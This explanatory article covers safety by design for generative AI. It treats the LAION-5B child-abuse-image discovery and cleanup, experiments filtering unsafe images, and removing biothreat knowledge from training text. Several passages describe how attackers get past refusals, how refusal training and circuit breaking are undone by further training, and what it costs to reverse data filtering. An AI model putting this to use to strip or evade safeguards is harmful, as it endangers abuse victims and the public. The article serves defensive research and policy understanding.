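# Safety by design for generative AI: the measures and who can carry them out

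## Safety by design and the people who can apply it

Safety by design is the practice of building protections into a product while people are designing, developing and maintaining it, instead of adding them after someone gets hurt. For generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request, this includes choosing the data a model learns from, training the model to decline certain requests, and fixing the product once the public is using it. Different organisations often do these jobs. Much of the argument over who should answer for an abusive picture or a piece of dangerous advice is therefore about which organisation could have taken which measures.

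### Where the idea comes from

The use of the term for online services goes back to Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the national regulator for online safety. In an early announcement, *Safety by design*, the office explained why it wanted a framework: "Retrofitting safety will never be optimal." The eSafety Commissioner (2019) then published three principles, covering the responsibilities of service providers, the empowerment and autonomy of users, and transparency and accountability. Under these principles, companies should evaluate features and reduce the risks before release, and "the burden of safety should never fall solely upon the end user", which still leaves users with a share. At the launch, Commissioner Julie Inman Grant said the initiative "shifts responsibility for safety back onto technology organisations themselves", as Computerworld's *eSafety launches 'Safety by Design'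 principles* reported.

The worries then were cyberbullying, trolling and the sharing of intimate images. In 2023 the office applied the same thinking to generative AI in a position statement. In the eSafety Commissioner's accompanying press release, *New industry recommendations to curb harms of generative AI*, Inman Grant warned that harms would get worse unless companies built in guardrails "from the outset". The office had just received its first reports of sexually explicit material that students had generated.

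Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) followed a year later. Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, drew up the paper with the group All Tech Is Human and companies including Hugging Face and Stability AI. Several AI companies and model hosts pledged to follow its principles. Thorn applied safety by design to three stages: "develop" (building the model), "deploy" (making it available or putting it into a product) and "maintain" (keeping it safe as circumstances and abusers' methods change). Thorn also marked which kinds of organisation each recommendation concerned.

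Counting maintenance as part of design stretches the original idea a little. A company that watches for abuse from the first day and repairs what it finds is doing what Thorn asks, while a company that scrambles after a newspaper story is retrofitting. From outside, the two repairs can look identical. There is also a more basic doubt, which AEI's *Is Safety by Design Ever Feasible in an Uncertain World* raises in its title: whether a company can foresee misuse well enough to design it away. (AEI is the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington.)

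### One model, from data to updates

The example here is an imaginary company that trains an image generator and sells access to it through an app. The stages below follow the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

The company begins by collecting pictures and captions, mostly from the web. At this stage its staff can leave out sources with a bad record, scan the rest for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and delete and report what they find. If the developer plans to release the model openly, Thorn also asks it not to put pictures of children and adult sexual content in the same training set, because a model that has learned each separately may be able to combine them. Filtering on this scale misses some harmful items, and Bengio,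 Clare and colleagues (2025) note in an interim update to the *International AI Safety Report* that the size of the datasets makes it hard to be sure every one is gone.

Next, pre-training turns the data into weights, the numbers that determine what the model produces. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Engineers can test the model during this stage and adjust the mix of data. Removing something from the weights afterwards is difficult. Researchers have tried "unlearning" methods, but others have reversed their effects by training the model further on fewer than 100 examples.

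In post-training, the company uses chosen examples and human ratings of the model's output to shape how it responds. The company can teach the model to refuse certain requests or to stop refusing harmless ones. The ratings are often inconsistent, and attackers can sometimes get past the refusals. Bengio and colleagues reported that in 2025, skilled attackers with ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time.

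The company then puts filters around the model. One classifier, a separate model that sorts material into allowed and disallowed, can check the user's prompt, and another can check the finished picture. Staff can retune or replace either classifier without retraining the generator. Together, the model and its filters form a system. In the same sense, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system built around several models, with a chat interface, web access and content processing.

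Product design determines who can use the system and for what. The company can forbid uploads of other people's photographs, set an age limit, add a button for reporting abuse or open the service to a small group first. These measures don't change the model, and public debate tends to overlook them. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* (2025) criticizes the way people keep confusing the safety of a model with the safety of the product consumers use.

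After release, the company can study user reports and records of use, then patch the problems it finds. It might rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the user's messages), use a stricter filter, train the model further or switch to a different model.

Developers have reason to apply all of these measures, not just the cheapest, because any of them can fail. They call this approach defence in depth. A request that gets past the refusal training, for example, may still be caught by the output filter. But most of the layers exist only as long as the company runs the system itself. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run the generator at home without filters or product rules, and the company can no longer monitor use or recall the copies. Refusal training remains in the published weights, but people can undo it. Modified open-weight image models have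 become the most common tools for making AI-generated CSAM, according to Bengio and colleagues. They cite early evidence that filtering the pre-training data holds up better against tampering, which would make this first stage the most important for open models.

### The actors

Six kinds of actor recur in these stages. Most of the examples in the table come from Thorn, which calls model hosts "AI providers". The EU AI Act defines "provider" and "deployer" differently.

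| Actor | What it does | Examples | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data host | Stores or distributes datasets | LAION, Common Crawl, Hugging Face | Which datasets people can download |
| Developer | Trains the model and controls its data and original weights | OpenAI, Meta, Stability AI | Training data, refusals, the decision to release |
| Model host | Distributes or runs other people's models | Civitai, GitHub, Hugging Face | Which models it lists, and its rules for uploads |
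| Deployer | Builds a model into a product or service | A shop with a customer-service chatbot | System prompt, filters, features, who gets access |
| Social platform | Lets people share what they have made | Reddit, TikTok, X | How far harmful output spreads |
| User | Prompts the system, and may modify an open-weight model | Anyone | What to ask for and what to publish |

The person who gets hurt may be none of these. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) add a "recipient" to their version of the chain, someone who experiences what the AI does but had no part in producing it. An example is a woman whose photograph a stranger puts into an image editor.

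One company can fill several roles. xAI trains the Grok models, runs the Grok chatbot and supplies it to X, a social network under the same ownership, so one owner is developer, deployer and social platform. Google appears under nearly every heading in Thorn's definitions. It is also common for one product to depend on several companies. When Mistral, a French developer of language models, added image generation to its chatbot in 2024, it used a model from the German company Black Forest Labs, so users who asked for a picture depended on both developers. Hopkins (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, argues that chains of outsourced models, data and tools are not modular enough for people to isolate a failure and correct it easily.

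### What it takes to prevent a harm

Whether an actor could have prevented a particular harm depends on four things, and an actor may have only some of them. Knowing the actor's role is not enough to tell.

To apply a safety measure, a company needs access to the part of the system that needs changing. Mistral could filter the pictures its chatbot returned, but Black Forest Labs chose the training images. A customer in that position has to rely on its supplier to have chosen them safely, and often cannot check. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviews what developers of open-weight models disclose about their safeguards and finds that they disclose little. FLUX, the Black Forest Labs family of image models, was one of just two whose technical reports mentioned choosing data with safety in mind.

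Some organizations also lack the money or skill to apply safety measures. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a small firm that dislikes how its supplier trained a model cannot train its own instead. Thorn sets aside a group of its own recommended measures partly because they are "out of reach for smaller organizations". These limits affect deployers most, because they are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, as Reed and colleagues note. Yet deployers adapt the model for the settings where the harm happens.

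Information is also divided between the firms that develop a model and those that use it. A developer knows its model's typical failures but not that a particular bank uses the model to answer customers in debt, and the bank may never hear about the failures. Reed and colleagues give three explanations for such gaps: firms keep what they know confidential, a firm may not realise that it has created a risk, and some risks arise only when two firms' components interact, so nobody could have foreseen them by examining one component.

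Outsiders tend to forget the need for legal permission. The obvious way to test whether an image generator can produce CSAM is to prompt it to do so, but Thorn warns that the attempt may itself break local law. It suggests that testers instead check separately whether the model produces adult sexual content and whether it produces realistic images of children. If it does both, and is good at combining concepts it learned separately, it can probably produce CSAM too. This conclusion is an inference, so it is less certain than the result of a direct test.

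### Who should answer for the result

Platform-level responsibility is the view that the company running the system should prevent harmful output and answer for it. The company chose the design and the default settings, and it profits from the product. It can also fix a problem once for everybody, instead of relying on millions of users to behave well every time. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that blocking prohibited content inside the model is more reliable than asking every downstream firm to build its own overlapping safeguard. Expert opinion leans this way. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to rate responsibility for addressing 24 risks on a scale from 1 to 5. Developers of general-purpose models typically scored 4 or 5, as did governments and other governance bodies, while users were at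 most "moderately" responsible. One expert compared this to social media, where individuals are responsible for the falsehoods they share but the platforms are "the best point of intervention". Members of the public gave similar answers in the survey behind *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), where 48.9% said government and regulators should address the harms, 46.7% named AI companies and 11.6% named end users.

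User-level responsibility is the view that the person who prompts or uses the system should answer for what it produces. That person knows the purpose of the request, and the company usually does not. The same editing tool can retouch wedding photographs or put a stranger in a degrading picture, and the harm happens only when somebody decides to use it that way. On this view a generator is a tool, and we do not normally hold toolmakers responsible for crimes their customers plan. The case looks stronger when the user has disguised a request to get it past a filter or stripped the safeguards from a downloaded model. Making a company answer for everything its customers do would also give it a strong reason to refuse lawful requests along with harmful ones, which would hurt honest users. The view extends to careless use. "It's really the user's responsibility to understand what limitations generative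 AI has," one participant in the public survey wrote, though the researchers thought this might ask too much of people while companies publish so little about those limitations.

The two sides often argue about different things, because being able to prevent a harm is not the same as being to blame for it. Blame depends not only on what someone could have done but also on what they intended, what they could have foreseen and what care they took. A model host may be able to delete a file in seconds and still bear little blame for one that nobody had reported. A man who tricks a generator into producing abuse images may be fully to blame, but punishing him does not change the generator, which will respond to the next person in the same way until the company changes it. Blame is harder to assign when the user meant no harm and simply trusted the answer. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) attributes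 part of this difficulty to systems that feel like collaborators, which leads people to defer to their apparent judgement even when they know better.

Surveys do not clearly separate fault from the ability to act. Saeri and colleagues distinguish capability, obligation and causal influence (roughly, who can act, who ought to take the lead, and who contributes to the harm), but their experts gave one combined rating. A high score for developers may therefore mean that the experts thought developers were at fault, or only that they thought developers had the means to act.

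Reed and colleagues consider treating an AI system as a machine that its user has chosen. They observe that legal responsibility for a failed machine depends on whether the failure was foreseeable and what precautions the person took, so it is not absolute and still depends partly on who knew what. Their own proposal, written with regulated businesses such as banks in mind, keeps the business that uses the AI chiefly responsible and extends duties up the supply chain according to each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm.

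## Child abuse images in the LAION-5B training dataset

LAION-5B is a public dataset for training image generators. Its maker, LAION, is a German nonprofit that gives away datasets and models for AI research. In December 2023, David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, showed in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that hundreds of entries in the dataset linked to known images of child sexual abuse. By then, developers had trained popular generators on LAION-5B, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, which anyone could download.

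LAION-5B is a list of about 5.85 billion web addresses of pictures, each with a caption, and contains no image files. LAION took the addresses from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, and the captions from the descriptions that web authors attach to pictures for people who cannot see them. Each entry also has a few automatic estimates, including how likely the picture is to be "unsafe", which mostly means pornographic. To train a model, a developer runs a program that downloads the pictures from these addresses. LAION therefore never distributed the images itself, but a laboratory that downloaded them in good faith ended up with illegal files on its disks.

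LAION had tried to keep such material out. Its software compared pictures with a list of unwanted terms, one of which was "underaged". Thiel thought this term was a poor choice because age of consent is a legal concept that an image model has not learned. LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility of CSAM in their datasets as early as 2021, in public chats on the group's Discord server, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

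### How Thiel searched it

Thiel began his investigation in September 2023, after someone outside Stanford had found suspicious entries and failed to get anyone to act. The law does not let researchers search for CSAM, so he could not look through the pictures himself. The dataset was also too big to check in full. The scanning service he used accepted about five image addresses a second by default, and at that rate checking all 5.85 billion pictures would have taken 37 years.

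That service was Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which works by hash matching. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes for abuse images they have already identified, so a company can check its own files against the list without anyone opening a picture. A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, changes completely if the file changes, so it finds only exact copies. PhotoDNA computes a perceptual hash, which reflects what the picture looks like and can still match after someone has resized it. Neither kind can find abuse images that aren't on a list. A researcher needs a classifier to find those, which estimates from past examples how likely a new picture is to be abusive and is sometimes wrong.

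Thiel used all of these, as he explained to Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. He started with the entries most likely to be pornographic and sent their web addresses to PhotoDNA, which fetched the pictures and reported matches. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose staff may legally view such images, checked the matches and removed errors. Thiel then searched for the nearest neighbours of each confirmed image, which are the entries with the most similar content according to numerical descriptions of the pictures. Removing errors first mattered because the search would also have returned the neighbours of any wrongly matched image. In one part of the dataset, 27 PhotoDNA matches led to 2,773 neighbours, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*.

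Thiel also ran the neighbours through PhotoDNA. A classifier from Thorn scored pictures that PhotoDNA did not recognise, and he passed the highest-scoring ones to C3P. Finally, he compared exact hashes from the dataset with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of CSAM in the United States.

The team examined more than 32 million entries, about half a percent of the total, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). Thiel found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008. Some of the rest may also have been CSAM, since C3P could not always judge a person's age from a picture. About 30% of the addresses Thiel checked no longer worked, so developers who downloaded the pictures earlier may have trained on images that no one can now trace. His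 "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what he had found.

### The repair

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before the report came out. In its account of the repair (LAION, 2024), the group complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. In computer security, researchers who find a flaw usually warn the owner of the system before publishing, so that there is time to fix it.

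Cleaning the list was awkward because datasets of this kind sit in repositories with a public history of changes. Thiel pointed out that if LAION had deleted only the bad entries, the history would have shown which ones they were, giving everyone a directory of abuse images.

LAION avoided this problem by removing many more entries. It obtained about 14 million hashes from C3P, 2.2 million from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and reports abuse images, and 3,114 from Thiel. It already had exact hashes of the dataset's pictures, which researchers had computed in early 2023 to stop people from swapping in false images, so its staff could compare the hashes without opening any links. Thiel's list matched 1,714 entries, C3P's 1,129 and the IWF's 18. Some entries matched more than one list, so LAION removed 2,236 links in total. It then removed about 65 million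 entries that had both a very high unsafe score and suspicious keywords.

The result, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024. A second, stricter version also leaves out most pornography and has 176 million fewer entries than the original. Anyone with an old copy can delete the entries that are missing from the new list. These include millions of harmless links, so the comparison doesn't reveal which ones are the 2,236.

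LAION goes too far when it calls 2,236 an upper bound and says it refutes the larger estimates, because the figure is an upper bound only on links that matched the lists. Hash lists miss pictures that nobody has reported, and exact hashes also miss a known picture if someone has cropped or compressed it. On the other hand, many of the 2,236 links were probably dead by then. LAION itself concluded that existing filters were not reliable enough without hash lists from expert organisations.

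The group could not recall copies that other people had made. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) describes one that was still available on Hugging Face to anyone with a free account. Hugging Face disabled access after Thorn reported it.

### The models already trained on it

Runway ML, a company in New York, released Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. The model built on work by a research group at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, and Stability AI paid for the computing. The training images came from LAION-5B.

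During training, each batch of pictures shifts the model's weights slightly. Deleting a link from the dataset afterwards doesn't change the weights, because the trained model no longer uses the pictures. The weights also have no separate entry for each picture that a developer could delete, because the effects of all the pictures are mixed together. To get a model that has never learned from the abuse images, a developer has to train a new one on data that doesn't contain them.

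Thiel told Hendrix that "the majority of the harm is really in the models", and urged websites to stop offering them. Little happened for eight months, until David Evan Harris and Dave Willner, two AI safety specialists, started asking companies why Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still available. Their IEEE Spectrum article, *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), reported that people had downloaded it from Hugging Face more than six million times in the previous month. On 29 August 2024, the day before LAION released its clean dataset, the model disappeared from Hugging Face. Hugging Face said it had not removed the model. Runway said it had, and called the removal a "planned deprecation" of old research models, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

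Stability AI stressed that it had neither released nor maintained version 1.5. Civitai, which also hosted hundreds of modified versions, told Harris and Willner that it did not know what data the model had been trained on and would remove it only if there was evidence of misuse. Three months later, Thorn had seen no sign that Civitai or GitHub had taken the model down. It remained the most popular starting point for people making AI-generated CSAM, who mostly used versions that hobbyists had trained further on adult pornography.

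### Why removing CSAM is not enough

An image generator trained on pictures of astronauts and pictures of horses can produce an astronaut on a horse, even if no such picture was in its training data. This ability, called compositional generalisation, is much of what makes these systems useful. It is also why Thorn warns about combining adult sexual content with ordinary pictures of children, both of which the early versions of Stable Diffusion had learned.

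We do not know how much the abuse images added to this. The confirmed ones make up roughly one in six million entries. In a passage that 404 Media quotes, Thiel wrote that their presence probably had some influence on the output but did not necessarily change it "drastically" beyond what the model could do by combining concepts. He worried more about pictures that appeared repeatedly, because repetition reinforces the image of a particular victim. Image generators can also memorise individual training pictures. These are good reasons to remove CSAM from training data even if the model could produce abuse images without it, but a developer who removes only the CSAM has not dealt with the model's ability to produce them by combining other concepts.

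For the other route, Thorn rates keeping children and adult sexual content apart in training data as a measure with significant impact, but acknowledges that heavy filtering could make a model worse at unrelated things. Stability AI filtered nudity out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, and some users protested. The Decoder reported that Emad Mostaque, then the company's chief executive, replied that no critic could explain why a model should contain both pornography and children. He also told them they could train the pornography back in themselves. Users can do this with any open-weight model, and Thorn acknowledges that careful curation of the training data for Stable Diffusion 1.5 would probably have had limited effect unless the hobbyists who modified the model had been careful too.

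### How much filtering achieves

Until recently it was hard to say how much filtering reduces harmful output, because companies keep their training data secret and their models differ in many other ways. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained PRX, a fairly small image generator with 1.2 billion parameters, and changed only the data. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which also supplied computing power.

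The researchers started with 7.94 million pictures that other image generators had made. A classifier marked 96,000 of them, or 1.2%, as unsafe. The classifier's nine categories included nudity, sexual content, violence, weapons, hate and self-harm. The collection contained no CSAM, which the team could not legally have used. They built seven training sets from this collection. They deleted every unsafe picture from one set, and duplicated unsafe pictures in others to raise their share to 5% and 9.6%. Smaller sets let them separate the effect of the share of unsafe pictures from the effect of their number.

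Each finished model then generated 10,000 images, 1,000 from ordinary prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts, which were written to elicit unsafe images. The last two columns show how many images the classifier flagged as unsafe.

| Training pictures | Unsafe share | Unsafe pictures | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0% | 0 | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% (as collected) | 96,000 | 0.9% | 22.8% |
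| 8.2 million | 5% | 412,000 | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 0.5% | 29.2% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 0.6% | 23.8% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 1.5% | 29.0% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 1.4% | 26.0% |

With ordinary prompts, the amount of unsafe training data made no measurable difference. With adversarial prompts, going from 5% unsafe data to none cut unsafe outputs from 28.2% to 18.3%. The researchers emphasise this result, but they had deliberately made the 5% set worse. Compared with the data as they collected it, filtering cut the rate by about a fifth, from 22.8% to 18.3%. Filtering did not reduce picture quality, or how well pictures matched their prompts, on standard measures. Three other classifiers gave quite different absolute rates but ranked the 0%, 1.2% and 5% models in the same order.

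The share of unsafe pictures mattered more than the number. The same 96,000 pictures led to more unsafe output in a set of one million than in a set of eight million. In an extra run with 0.6% unsafe data, training for twice as long barely changed the result. Unsafe pictures added 4.1 percentage points to unsafe output across all prompts. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe pictures in the original collection but accounted for only 0.8 of those points, while nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8. The amount of hate and self-harm in the output hardly changed with the amount in the training data, perhaps because these categories depend more on context than on appearance. A developer with a limited budget should therefore filter sexual material first.

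Filtering still left a floor of 18.3% on adversarial prompts, or 16.6% across all 10,000. Friedrich and colleagues tested several explanations for it:

- The classifier might have missed unsafe pictures. The team rebuilt the set using only pictures that four different classifiers all considered safe, which meant discarding another 14.7%. The overall rate fell only to 13.6%.
- Synthetic training pictures might be to blame. A model trained on 1.5 million filtered photographs from the web did worse, at 23.1%.
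- The text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers for the generator, might carry unsafe meanings. Replacing it with SafeCLIP, an encoder that its makers had trained to suppress them, lowered the overall rate from 16.6% to 9.6%. Some of that gain came simply from changing encoders, since ordinary CLIP gave 14.7%.

The remaining explanation is the generator itself, which apparently combines safe parts into unsafe pictures. That fits compositional generalisation, but the researchers inferred it by ruling out alternatives and did not observe it directly. Whether the filtered model produces an unsafe picture also depends partly on chance. In another test of that model, they ran 256 prompts 16 times each. Only 2% of the prompts produced an unsafe picture every time, while 40% did so on some attempts.

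Further training also removed most of the benefit of filtering, even though nobody was trying to undo it. When the team trained the models further on about 3,000 attractive and entirely safe pictures, the filtered model's overall rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, while the rate for the model trained on the original collection rose from 20.6% to 26.6%. The filtered model's advantage shrank from four percentage points to little more than one, but SafeCLIP's advantage mostly survived. The researchers suspect that the extra training made the models more capable and realistic. Bengio and colleagues cited early evidence that data filtering resists tampering better than other safeguards, and this result is a reason to be careful with that claim for image models.

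These results don't show how a thousand abuse images affected Stable Diffusion, because the lowest nonzero share of unsafe pictures in the experiment was some 35,000 times the share of confirmed CSAM in LAION-5B. They are more useful for judging the effect of the adult material. LAION's stricter version leaves out about 3% of the original entries, most of them pornographic, a share within the range the team tested.

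### Who could have acted

LAION had the best opportunity, because it could have checked every picture against hash lists before publishing the dataset. Thiel thinks working with a child-safety organisation would have let it remove all the known images. But it needed other organisations' lists. In *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?*, a Hugging Face user, mattmdjaga, asked about the filtering of one dataset, and a LAION member answered that the group probably lacked access to all of NCMEC's hashes. The choice of lists also mattered. LAION already had a partnership with the IWF when the report appeared, but the IWF's lists found 18 links, while C3P's found more than a thousand.

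NCMEC, C3P and the IWF therefore held information that dataset makers could not legally gather for themselves. The three organisations have reason to be careful with it, since offenders could misuse lists of links. LAION has proposed a shared scheme for researchers. Because hobbyists have more trouble than companies getting tools like PhotoDNA, Thorn suggests that large institutions clean datasets, have outside auditors check them, and then publish them.

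The developers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 could have done a good deal without any hash list. LAION had published an unsafe score with every entry, and nearly all the abuse images it later matched had scores above 0.95. Leaving out high-scoring pictures would have removed most of the known CSAM and much of the pornography at once. Thiel looked at high-scoring entries first, so his own finds were bound to cluster there, but LAION's comparison covered the whole dataset and showed the same pattern. The developers also decided to release the weights, after which they could not correct the copies. (Some companies have since reported on how they filter their own training data, under the 2024 child-safety pledge.)

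Hugging Face could remove datasets and models from its site. It disabled the stray copy of LAION-5B after Thorn complained, but left Stable Diffusion 1.5 up until Runway withdrew it. Some of the abuse images were hosted on Reddit, X and WordPress sites. Many such platforms scan images at upload, which misses those posted before scanning began or before they were added to a list of known abuse images. Thiel suggested that platforms also scan the images they already store.

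An ordinary user of an image generator could do almost none of this. Users could not tell whether a model had been trained on CSAM, legally search the data for it, or remove its effects from the weights. Even the person who tipped off Stanford after finding suspicious entries in a public dataset could make no progress until a laboratory with access to PhotoDNA investigated. Users can refuse to ask for abuse images, and hobbyists can refuse to build or share models that make them easier to produce.

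## Removing dangerous biology from training text

Developers of language models can also leave harmful material out of the training data, much as LAION tried to keep abuse images out of its dataset. One of the main worries with text is that a model trained on virology papers could help someone make a biological weapon. Refusal training leaves such information in the weights, and people can undo that training in an open-weight model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared language models trained from scratch with and without documents related to biological threats. The researchers came from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

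### How the filter worked

The team's examples of what to remove came from WMDP, a public set of exam questions and scientific papers that other researchers had compiled to measure weapons-related knowledge. The questions cover facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but close to what a weapon-maker would need. One is about which viruses are good at carrying genes into cells, which also matters for gene therapy.

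A language model extracted 6,178 technical terms from the WMDP papers. The filtering software searched every training document for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two, about 92% of the total. It could then pass the rest to a classifier, which the team trained on almost 200,000 documents to tell biothreat papers from other biology and ordinary text. The word search takes little computing power and leaves only a small part of the data for the classifier to process. Building and running the full filter added 0.83% to the computing needed to train a model.

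The models trained first on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of science and instructions. The "strong" filter deleted every document with two or more listed terms, without using the classifier. It removed 8.4% of documents in the web phase and 9.4% in the final phase. The "weak" filter did the same in the web phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 5.0%. Every model had 6.9 billion parameters. The team replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones so that every model trained on the same amount of text.

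The researchers compared the filtered models with an unfiltered model and with versions of the unfiltered model to which they had applied circuit breaking. This post-training method scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material and is meant to leave its other processing unchanged.

### What the models could still answer

Always picking the longest answer to WMDP's multiple-choice questions gives a score of 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a separate "cloze" test of 1,076 questions, they never showed the model the options together and instead checked which answer it assigned the highest probability.

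| Filter | Biothreat questions, multiple choice | Biothreat questions, cloze | MMLU (57 school and university subjects) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering lowered the models' scores to roughly the level of guessing on the cloze test, but they stayed about ten points above guessing on multiple choice, where circuit breaking worked better. General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it probably doesn't show that filtering improves a model.

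### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

Refusal training changes how a model responds to certain questions but leaves the facts needed to answer them in the weights. Undoing it only requires changing the response, and a few examples can be enough. Circuit breaking and unlearning methods are meant to change more than the response, but they also start with a model that has already learned the facts, and further training tends to bring those facts back quickly. If a model was trained on filtered text, an attacker has to teach it the subject, which takes suitable documents and more computing.

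O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training their models further on the biothreat papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models relearned some of the material but still scored well below the unfiltered model at the end (O'Brien 2026, in a LessWrong thread).

The team also trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, to imitate a customer adapting a model for harmless purposes. This quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' biothreat scores. By contrast, training the filtered image generators in the previous section on a few thousand harmless pictures removed most of the benefit of filtering. A likely reason is that an image generator can assemble an unsafe picture from safe parts, whereas ordinary encyclopedia articles don't contain the parts of a specialised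 laboratory result.

The researchers tried and failed to strengthen the effect by having an AI model rewrite the biothreat papers with false information, then adding the fake papers to the final phase of training. They expected a misinformed model to be harder to retrain than an uninformed one, but the fake papers often raised the model's score on the biothreat questions. They suspect the papers made the model familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

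This durability matters most for open-weight models, where any lasting protection has to be in the weights themselves.

But 10,000 steps is a lot only by comparison with earlier safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) later put the computing cost of reversing the safeguard at under $100. They assume that the attacker already has a suitable dataset and, more pessimistically than O'Brien and colleagues, that 10,000 steps are enough to recover the lost performance. O'Brien and colleagues expect the dataset to be the main obstacle. WMDP, a harmless substitute for dangerous material, cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to compile. However, that figure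 includes writing the exam questions, and nobody has established how good an attacker's data would need to be.

### Information supplied from outside

A filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new questions based on summaries of biology papers, asking each one with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. In practice, a user or a search tool could supply the text, so a model that has never learned a fact may still find it online and explain it.

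Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the summaries, which is a good reason to combine it with filtering. But the combination failed when the researchers both trained the models further and gave them the summaries.

The paper played down this problem in a footnote, on the grounds that a person with a search tool could read the papers without the model. O'Brien has since changed position, because AI agents now carry out long pieces of work and so can help even people who already have the information. "I know how to code, yet I still get tremendous uplift," O'Brien writes of using agents to run experiments. O'Brien now worries that the paper was too optimistic and that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution. On this view, aggressive filtering may work for a while but will fail as models improve.

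A commenter in the same thread raised a related objection, that a capable enough model could work out the missing facts from general science. Tests on a 6.9-billion-parameter model can't rule this out. Removing general science too would prevent it, but would ruin the model for most scientific work.

### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its own experiment in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training text. They trained models in pairs, one on filtered text and the other on the same amount of unfiltered text. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop in general knowledge, coding or prose.

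Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction, because the unfiltered model was 8.7 points better than guessing and the filtered one 5.8 points better. The same calculation for the multiple-choice test in *Deep Ignorance* gives 42% for the strong filter and 50% for the weak one. The two experiments used different models and questions, so these percentages can't show whether Anthropic's filter works better or worse than the other two, but in both experiments at least half of the measured advantage over guessing remained after filtering.

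Choosing a filter was difficult. Anthropic's most accurate classifier on labelled examples used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on the whole training set. When the researchers used it to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without filtering. They suggest that the labelled examples, which AI models had written, were too unlike real training documents. They gave their model's size only as "medium" and left the question of restoring the removed knowledge to later work.

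### Larger models and newer tests

Leading models are far larger than any of these. Larger models learn more from each example, so the few documents that a filter misses could affect them more. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

Experiments so far suggest that filtering has a larger effect on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their main method hid individual medical words and phrases but kept the rest of each document. It left their largest model about as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Deleting whole documents had a much smaller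 effect, equivalent to training with about one thirtieth of the computing.

Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in models of up to 3 billion parameters that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data did more harm to the larger models' performance on viruses, and barely affected their performance on other proteins. But further training restored almost all of the lost ability, and the computing cost less than $80 for the largest model. That cost rose with model size, so it might become a serious obstacle for much larger models. Still, Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to restrict access to the models or to the relevant data.

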